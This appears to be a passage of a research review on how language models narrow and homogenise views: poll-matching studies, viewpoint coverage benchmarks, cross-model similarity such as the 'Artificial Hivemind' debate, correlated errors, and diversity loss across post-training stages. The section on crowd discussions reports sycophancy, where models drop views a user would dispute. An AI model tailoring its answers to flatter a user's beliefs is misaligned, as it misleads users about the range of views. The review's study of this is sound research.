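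$$W = 0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.30$$

With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score for the question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{0.30}{3} = 0.90,$$

where 1 is a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues average this over all the questions.

The first model scores 0.90, which looks good, even though it has dropped the views of a fifth of the group. The second model also scores 0.90, but its answers have shifted toward one side without narrowing. Because the score is the same in both cases, a study of narrowing also has to report how spread out the answers are.

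Matching poll results perfectly wouldn't make a model neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that studies comparing models with polls don't argue that the public's spread of opinion is the neutral position.

### What the polls showed

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups they examined, such as Democrats or people over 65, was closer to overall American opinion than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

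The base models' answers were closest to those of people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-paid people. One of the post-trained models, text-davinci-003, put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option for most questions. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which made them more uniform than those of the Democrats they resembled. Prompting models to answer as a particular group usually brought their answers somewhat closer to that group's, but they still represented some groups better than others.

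Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resemble the workers who rated answers for OpenAI, many of whom were young and had degrees. Hardly any were over 65, an age group that all the models represented poorly. This suggests that post-training caused part of the tilt, but the resemblance is weak evidence, and the base models also represented older people poorly. The study does not link the results to Wikipedia or any other single source.

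Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, combines questions from two international surveys. The one model they tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they prompted it to answer from another country's perspective, its answers moved toward that country's but sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of the language's speakers. According to Sorensen and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues also found that the model concentrated probability on a few options where people's answers were spread out, so this result also combines tilt with narrowing. Because Durmus and colleagues examined only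 one finished model, they couldn't trace either effect to a source in its training data.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but researchers still use the questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Each country's answers to a question count as a separate set, which gives 28,763 sets of human answers to compare with a model's.

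### Do multiple-choice answers show what a model would write?

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to ordinary writing. Developers encourage post-trained models to decline to take sides on contentious issues, yet some of these models chose the "refused" option as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time, so the format may have drawn out opinions that the models would seldom have expressed in conversation.

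Paul Röttger and colleagues developed this objection in a 2024 paper, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people how far they agree with 62 statements. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the quiz's options. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently without a forced choice, and that the answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and phrased the statement. The answers changed again when the models could write freely.

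This matters for narrowing as well as tilt. A model that puts 99 percent of its probability on one answer letter might still write an essay that covers both sides. If it puts 99 percent on "agree" for one phrasing and 99 percent on "disagree" for another, it looks narrow in each test but varied when the two are combined. We can't infer much from either result about the opinions a user would see.

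One partial remedy is to phrase each statement in many ways, as Ceron and colleagues did when they compared models' political stances with those in the models' training corpora. This makes the average response more reliable, but the model still only agrees or disagrees with a statement.

In 2025, Röttger and another group of colleagues introduced IssueBench, which tests models on the kind of writing people request. They collected about 3,900 templates, such as a request to write a blog post, and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They worded each issue neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, then combined these versions with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts. Models often took the same side of an issue across many requests, and models from different developers leaned in very similar ways. All of them were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on the issues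 where the researchers could compare them with American voters.

So at least some of the tilt in the polls also appears in ordinary writing. IssueBench also provides some evidence of narrowing, since a model that takes one side in thousands of blog posts and essays leaves the other side out of most of them. But the benchmark doesn't count the distinct arguments in those texts, and a one-sided essay can contain many. The similarity between models could come from sources they all trained on, including Wikipedia, or from similar post-training.

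### How many views does one answer cover?

Users may not see fewer views just because a model's answers vary little across many attempts. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-training makes answers longer, so that one answer often covers what a base model would have spread over several. On this account, much of the apparent loss of variety is a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, two of the standards set out by Sorensen and colleagues, so the number of views within a single answer also matters.

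Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and the other 45 were about subjects such as family, religion and work. Each participant took three questions and did three things for each:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented that view.
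3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups that agreed with each other, and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. The score for a question is the share of viewpoints covered:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints}}$$

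The study found six viewpoints on gun control. The model o4-mini covered two of them, the call for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent), for a score of 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it raises the score to 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

Across all 60 questions, the models averaged 0.39. DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.42) and Gemma 3 27B lowest (0.35), but most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. A model that covered one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the size of the group that held it, a model that always covered only the largest group's view would have scored 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 did better, by less than 0.01. The models often missed the largest group's view as well as unusual ones.

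Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer models on only the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings people would give. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, while the best of the original eight had scored 0.36 on these questions. In an earlier check, one model's predicted score had differed from its score based on human ratings by 0.10, so the order of the top few means little. The results give no sign that newer models cover more views, though developers have since released even newer ones.

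### Is the coverage really that low?

Very few people held some of the viewpoints. About 60 people answered each question, and the method divided them into an average of seven groups on the general questions and nearly ten on the political ones. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering one viewpoint out of four, but only one person in 60 held that viewpoint, so its weighted score was 0.017.

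The rating may also undervalue balanced answers. Someone who reads six positions and rejects five of them could reasonably say that the answer only partly represents their view. If everyone rates it that way, an answer that covers every view scores zero. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with the automatic version of the test, in which the judge estimates whether the whole answer would represent one person's view.

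In another respect the test is too generous, because it doesn't penalize answers for including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting coverage together with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. If an answer presents eight views, including five of the six that people hold, its coverage is 5/6 (0.83) but its validity is only 5/8 (0.63). A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it could generate, but its validity would fall.

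Combining the eight models' answers raises coverage to 0.69, which suggests that the models miss different views. Part of that rise must be luck, though, because some groups will pass at least once when they have eight chances to get an average of 4 from a handful of people.

### Coverage and political lean

Low coverage is evidence of narrowing, since views that people hold are missing from the answers. It doesn't show which way a model leans, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with another study's ratings of political slant. People tended to rate the models with higher coverage as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many views is different from being centrist. The distinction is surely right, but the comparison included only seven models, and a correlation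 that strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time in such a small sample.

The scores are weak evidence about where the narrowing comes from, because all the models had been through post-training and the researchers didn't examine their training data. Coverage was lower on political questions, which encyclopedias treat at length, than on questions such as whether soulmates are real (about 0.28 against 0.43). One might expect this if reference works narrowed models' opinions, but the political questions also divided people into more groups. Multiplying each score by the average number of viewpoints removes most of the difference, giving roughly 2.7 views per answer on the political questions and 3.0 on the others.

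A better test would have the same participants rate Wikipedia's article on gun control, and several newspaper articles on it, the same way they rated the models' answers. If the models' answers mostly omitted the views missing from the Wikipedia article, rather than those missing from the newspaper articles, that would be a reason to suspect that training on Wikipedia contributed to the omissions.

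### Book reviews and online discussions

Other researchers use existing writing to establish the range of human views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model-written book reviews with readers' own reviews. When prompted to write as different kinds of people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 percent of the topics that readers raised, while GPT-4.1 covered 63 percent at best, less than a much smaller Llama model. All the models did considerably worse at reproducing whole perspectives, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) defines as the combinations of points that occur together in one review. A count of topics would therefore miss most of this narrowing, because a set of reviews can mention nearly everything readers talk about and still lack many of their perspectives.

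Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's free-form responses to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. If the missing claims are mostly ones the user would dispute, the answers are both narrower and tilted toward whatever the user believes. A model's training data is the same whether or not the user reveals a belief, so gaps in that data can't by themselves explain the drop, and the model could evidently have presented more views than it did.

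## Do different models give the same answers?

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has left out a view can ask another chatbot, but this helps only if the second has different gaps. Suppose one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief. Each is completely repetitive, but a person who asks both gets two ideas. If both models instead produce the same ten metaphors in the same proportions, each is fairly varied, but asking the second is no more useful than asking the first again. Researchers therefore have to measure similarity between models separately from variety within one model's answers.

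Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that eight models together covered more viewpoints than any one of them, which suggests that consulting several models helps somewhat. Most other researchers who have compared models emphasise how alike the models are.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known comparison is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They started with 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4, and used another model to pick out the 26,070 that could have many good answers. From these they chose 100 test queries, such as requests for a metaphor about time, a motto for a social media page or a description of a range of iPhone cases.

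Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. They treated values above 0.8 as a sign of heavy repetition.

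Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79 percent of the combinations of model and query, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing the phone cases. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced identical mottos, which is less surprising because they have the same developer.

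Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each query and counted how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer. The researchers concluded that combining several models may add less variety than people expect.

### Rivers, thieves and weavers

The paper's main illustration was a plot of the answers about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, a large one of answers comparing time to a river and a smaller one of answers comparing it to a weaver. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description by having a language model record what each answer compared time to. They used 750 new answers of their own and 2,150 original answers from 43 of the models in the first study.

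| Comparison | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because some answers contain several metaphors.)

Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so weaving wasn't a second cluster in either. The plot was misleading because it reduced vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

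This correction doesn't make the models look much more varied. Most of the less common metaphors in the new answers came from 132 responses that offered several to choose from, and five models produced most of those responses. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, 85 percent chose the river, and the Hill-Shannon diversity was only 1.86.

Time was also an unusually narrow topic. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, including love, silence and food, time drew the least varied answers from individual models and the third least varied when the researchers pooled all the models. The rarer answers still matter for remedies, because they show that at least some models can already produce other metaphors and might do so more often with a different prompt.

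### How alike should two answers be?

The larger dispute is about the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, rather than answers to unrelated queries. They found these pairs among the original answers in two ways, by grouping the vectors and by having a language model sort the texts by core idea.

Pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold 32 percent of the time with the first method and 20 percent with the second, so a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can count as heavy repetition. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of the pairs passed, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is about two to three times those rates, so some of the original effect remains.

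The remaining effect is harder to interpret, because the new baseline leaves out every pair that expresses the same idea, and any real collection of answers contains some. If 100 people wrote metaphors about time and 30 of them chose a river, their answers would probably exceed this baseline too. The excess is good evidence that models repeat ideas, but it doesn't show that they do so more than people do.

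The excess is also weaker evidence about different models than about a single one, because the 61 percent figure compares repeated answers from the same model. The lowest average similarity between two different models was 0.71, which is about the median for pairs of answers with different ideas (0.70 to 0.72). By this measure, the least similar pairs of models were hardly more alike than two answers with different ideas.

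On the other hand, the new baseline could be too strict. It comes entirely from models' answers, so a writing style that all models share would raise it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated queries were no more similar when they came from the same model than from different ones, which suggests that style alone has little effect. But they couldn't rule out that style matters more when the answers are about the same subject.

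If nothing in the answers showed which model wrote them, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool of 1,250 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. The actual count of eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models' answers were still somewhat distinct. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers who each answered 50 times.

Neither team has a human baseline for these queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they left out the results. People may well favour the river too, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus.

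Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper in October 2026. In it, they describe the two clusters more cautiously and acknowledge that answers to unrelated queries aren't a matched baseline. They don't cite the critique, so the revision may not be a reply to it.

The two teams now disagree less about the data than about its significance. Jiang and colleagues have shown that many models favour the same few ideas and sometimes the same words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but have shown that the original threshold exaggerates the concentration. Whether models are more alike than people is a question for other studies.

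### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. They measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) between each pair of answers, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
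| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on all three tests, although the average model scored about as well as the average person for originality. Some of the gap came from how models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses for objects, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the size of the original.

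They also compared five models from Meta's Llama family. These were almost as different from each other (0.441) as unrelated models (0.445), so choosing a model from another company would have added little variety.

This is a fairer comparison than asking one model the same question repeatedly, because each person and each model counted as a separate participant. But the people differed in age and background, while every model had the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Developers have since replaced all seven models. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reached the same conclusion.

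Newer models may be even more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models that different companies released at around the same time. On the test about uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They took one answer per model for each prompt and didn't adjust for length, so part of the trend could come from newer models writing longer or more standardised answers.

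This trend is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that most newer models make a wider range of claims. If two models each learn the same hundred extra facts about the Berlin Wall, each model's claims become more varied and the two models become more alike.

A study of peer review casts particular doubt on the 0.8 similarity threshold in *Artificial Hivemind*. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used the same program to turn texts into vectors and compared reviews of 60 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, already above the threshold, while AI reviews of the same papers averaged 0.882. The human figure isn't a baseline for metaphors, since reviews of one paper inevitably discuss the same methods and results, but it shows that a fixed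 threshold can't distinguish models giving similar answers from people discussing the same subject.

The AI reviews were still more alike than the human ones, and the gap was clearer in the sections on weaknesses and questions, where a second reviewer should be most useful. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores, so their agreement did not mainly reflect the human reviewers' judgment.

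Variety matters more when researchers want new ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models from four companies proposed hypotheses, using published work in materials science and biology. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. The proposals were less alike than the models' answers to a comparison task with one right answer, which was to work out the hypothesis behind a set of experiments. Still, a scientist would have gained little by consulting a second model instead of asking the first one again.

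### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two large collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

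Which company made a model had little effect on how often it agreed with others. In the Hugging Face results, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. In the HELM results, coming from the same company raised it by about 2 points, and two models of average accuracy from different companies still chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

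However, random guessing is a weak baseline for the same reason as answers to unrelated queries. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Two models that err independently will then match on 54 percent of their shared mistakes (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), compared with 33 percent if they guessed at random. Much of the agreement on HELM could come from questions like this. The same objection applies to the Colombian law test, in which models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. A better baseline would be how often two people who miss the same question choose the same wrong answer.

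The higher agreement between more accurate models may mean that they are converging, but it may also have a less worrying explanation. An accurate model gets most of the straightforward questions right, so its remaining mistakes are probably concentrated on misleading questions and on those where the answer key is wrong. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake.

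The high correlation that Spiro found between models' forecasting errors is also hard to interpret. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left it about the same. But some of the correlation comes from events that would surprise any forecaster. If two forecasters independently give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points. The much lower correlation for human forecasters came from earlier research, so it may not be a fair comparison for these events.

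Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked the more practical question of whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that happens at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

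Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the overlap is 9.8 percent, and with a correlation of 0.26, it is 8.2 percent. Reducing the correlation by more than a quarter therefore removes only about a sixth of the shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of this size in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family (8.9 against 8.4 percent). The rate for individual pairs ranged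 from 0.5 to 29 percent. For a user who wants a second opinion, the second model's accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

That advice is for questions of fact. On questions with several defensible answers, a more accurate model won't necessarily offer a different view.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. They showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any single employer.

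Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They suggested that these systems would tend to fail the same people. Wikipedia could be such a component, since competing developers train on the same articles.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates the problem in hiring. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews.

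Random ranking exaggerates the problem, because 20 careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people. The paper also cites an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more employers to choose from.

A view that no popular model mentions is like an applicant whom everyone rejects. People can find a view that one model leaves out by asking another, but if all of them leave it out, people would have to look elsewhere and might not know there was anything to look for.

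### Why do models agree?

There are at least four possible reasons:

- Models train on much of the same text, including Wikipedia.
- Some models train on text that other models wrote, either because developers collect it deliberately or because it has spread across the web.
- Developers use similar methods and preferences in post-training.
- One answer really is the best, and good models find it.

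Models give similar answers even when no single answer is best, such as when they are asked for a metaphor for time. They also agree on many wrong answers, although tempting options and faulty answer keys explain some of that. Shared human views don't fully explain the agreement either. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of how people and models from different cultures rate emotions, models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's.

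The other three reasons are much harder to separate. Models from the same company often share training text, synthetic data and similar post-training, so comparing models from different companies changes all three at once. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o may have used the same phrase for phone cases because one model's outputs entered the other's training data, or because both trained on the same advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but say they can't identify the cause without knowing how companies trained their models. Patel and colleagues can't separate these explanations either.

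In one unusual case on the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Similar training text alone seems very unlikely to produce such a close match, so the models may have an undisclosed link, or the leaderboard's data may contain an error.

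Models can give similar answers without training on the same documents, since separately built corpora can have very similar political leanings. Removing one shared source might therefore change little if the rest of the web expresses the same views in similar proportions.

Wikipedia's effect is especially hard to isolate because nearly every model in these studies probably trained on it. Researchers could test for it by training several models with Wikipedia and several matched models without it, varying the sample of other text within each group. If Wikipedia makes models agree, two models trained on it should give more similar answers than two trained without it. Equal similarity in both groups would mean that the agreement comes mainly from something else.

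## Does the narrowing come from pretraining or from later training?

Language models may give similar answers because they learn a wide range of claims and views in pretraining and lose much of it in post-training. If so, users would still get narrow answers even if a developer removed every encyclopedia from the pretraining corpus.

### Comparing versions of the same model

To test this explanation, researchers give the same prompts to versions of a model saved at several points in its training and compare how varied the answers are. The versions share the same pretraining, so any change between them must come from a later stage. This test is possible only if the developer releases the intermediate versions, so most of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI's open models: OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which the institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1).

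Post-training for these models begins with fine-tuning on example answers, many written by other models. Preference training on ranked answers follows, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the answers that pass a check more likely.

Base models are hard to compare with their post-trained versions because they don't reliably follow instructions. A base model might respond to a question with more questions or with nonsense. Nonsense varies widely, so a careless comparison would exaggerate how much variety post-training removes. Researchers can keep a base model on task by adding an introduction or a few examples to its prompt, but then the two models no longer get the same prompt, and the added text can change the range of answers.

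The sampling settings cause a similar problem. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a temperature of 0.6 for every version of Olmo 3, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. The lower temperature probably made the base model's answers less varied, so post-training may remove more variety than they measured.

### Random numbers, poems and colours

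Earlier studies compared models with and without some of this later training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it, each in two sizes. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly ahead. The post-trained versions chose 7 far more often, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7, so the base model may have learned its slight preference from human writing before post-training strengthened it.

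West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew how likely they were to play each move. Per 100 rounds, the larger base model had 15 more losses than wins, while the post-trained versions had between 21 and 50 more. The post-trained versions were easier to exploit because their moves were more predictable.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Each model played many different people, answering as each one which colour they associated with a word, or which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The preference-trained model in each pair was generally less varied than its partner. But in most pairs both models had already been fine-tuned, so the study provides little evidence about base models. The one base model, Llama 2, gave too many invalid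 answers to include in the results.

Preference training also accounted for little of the gap between models and people. On the colour task, where people scored 15.8 for variety, it lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5. None of the models without it came close to the human score on that task, though a few reached the human level on the comparisons of animals and politicians. Most of the gap on colours must have come from pretraining, from fine-tuning, or from the difficulty of making one model stand in for 150 people.

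### Which stage removes the most variety?

In the most detailed comparison, Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about contested subjects. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average.

The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the first two stages and starts with reinforcement learning.

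Two other studies measured variety at each stage of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured how hard it was for another model to predict one of OLMo 2's answers after reading nine others, with a penalty for implausible text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Tülu 3's continuations of a poem differed from each other. The table converts all the results to percentages of the base model's score.

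| Model | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58% |
| Tülu 3 70B (poems) | −54 | −22 | not given | 24% before the last stage |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

(The studies used different measures and prompts, so it makes more sense to compare the stages within a row than the totals in different rows.)

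The stage that removes the most variety evidently differs between models. Fine-tuning appears to remove the most from every model that goes through it, but the figure for Instruct is misleading because its developers started from the fine-tuned version of Think, which had already lost 62 percent of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning it again on different examples raised its variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base level. Preference training then removed 23 points, the largest loss from any of Instruct's own stages. Karouzos and colleagues also cite an earlier study of story writing in which DPO caused the steepest drop.

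One proposed explanation for the difference between Think and Instruct is that they were fine-tuned on different examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers from only two models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This seems plausible, because a model trained to imitate two similar models should sound like them. But the examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, and nobody has yet tested the effect of changing only the number of models that wrote them.

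Karouzos and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that Think's answers were alike because it reasoned its way to the same conclusion each time. When they made it answer without reasoning, it became less accurate, but on almost every task its answers were no more varied.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but it was much less capable. Its versions correctly answered 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics questions on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97 percent of the time.

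### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. If post-training had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. But 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and between 57 and 64 percent remained for mathematics. Less of the loss remained on two programming tests, 38 percent on one and under 10 percent on the other.

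Questions of opinion have no answer key, so this check can't be applied to them. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested subjects, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety, well above its average loss. This result is the most relevant to a model's range of views, but it is hard to interpret. When a separate program checked for contradictions, Think's answers to these prompts still often contradicted each other, while Instruct's did so less. Think's answers may still have expressed different opinions in similar language, or they may just have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't identify which views disappeared.

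Their measures also compare whole answers with each other, so they miss variety within an answer. Post-trained models often put into one long answer what a base model would spread over several, so some of the measured loss of variety may not reduce the number of views each user sees.

On some tasks, counting different words would have made it seem that variety had increased. In Think's stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

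### Does the base model already have favourite answers?

Post-training might reduce variety by giving a model new favourite answers or by making it choose its old favourites more often. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for the second explanation.

They first gave the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* to Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. For most queries, the answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The queries that drew the most repetitive answers also stayed much the same from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. But even answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7 on these queries, so these scores aren't strong evidence that the fine-tuned models kept repeating the same idea.

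Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 ordinary instructions and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the examples covered the five topics they planned to test, or used the comparisons they expected to see. The model still clearly favoured particular metaphors for four of the five topics. Since these comparisons weren't in the fine-tuning examples, the model had probably learned them in pretraining.

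Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples and asked the model for 100 metaphors per topic:

- When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the answers.
- When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1 to 12 percent.
- When it compared the topic to a food, the model didn't pick it up at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still chose a river 48 percent of the time.

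Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning needs much less evidence to strengthen an existing preference than to create a new one. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, which seems too strong, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training examples. Those copies made up less than 1 percent of the examples, and commercial developers could easily repeat an idea far more often.

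They also tested three base models without any fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's completions were varied when the prompt introduced a metaphor about time and left the sentence unfinished. When the researchers put a cheerful, assistant-like offer of help before the same prompt, 87 percent of its completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85 percent of its completions, and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent. The effect was weaker for other topics. For example, the most common metaphor for hope appeared in only 29 to 34 percent of completions.

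This is good evidence that a base model can produce narrow answers without post-training, but it doesn't show that the model's range was narrow all along. The same model gave varied answers to the plainer prompt. It may have learned that text in an assistant's voice tends to be more conventional than other text. Post-training would then narrow the answers partly by making the model use that voice all the time.

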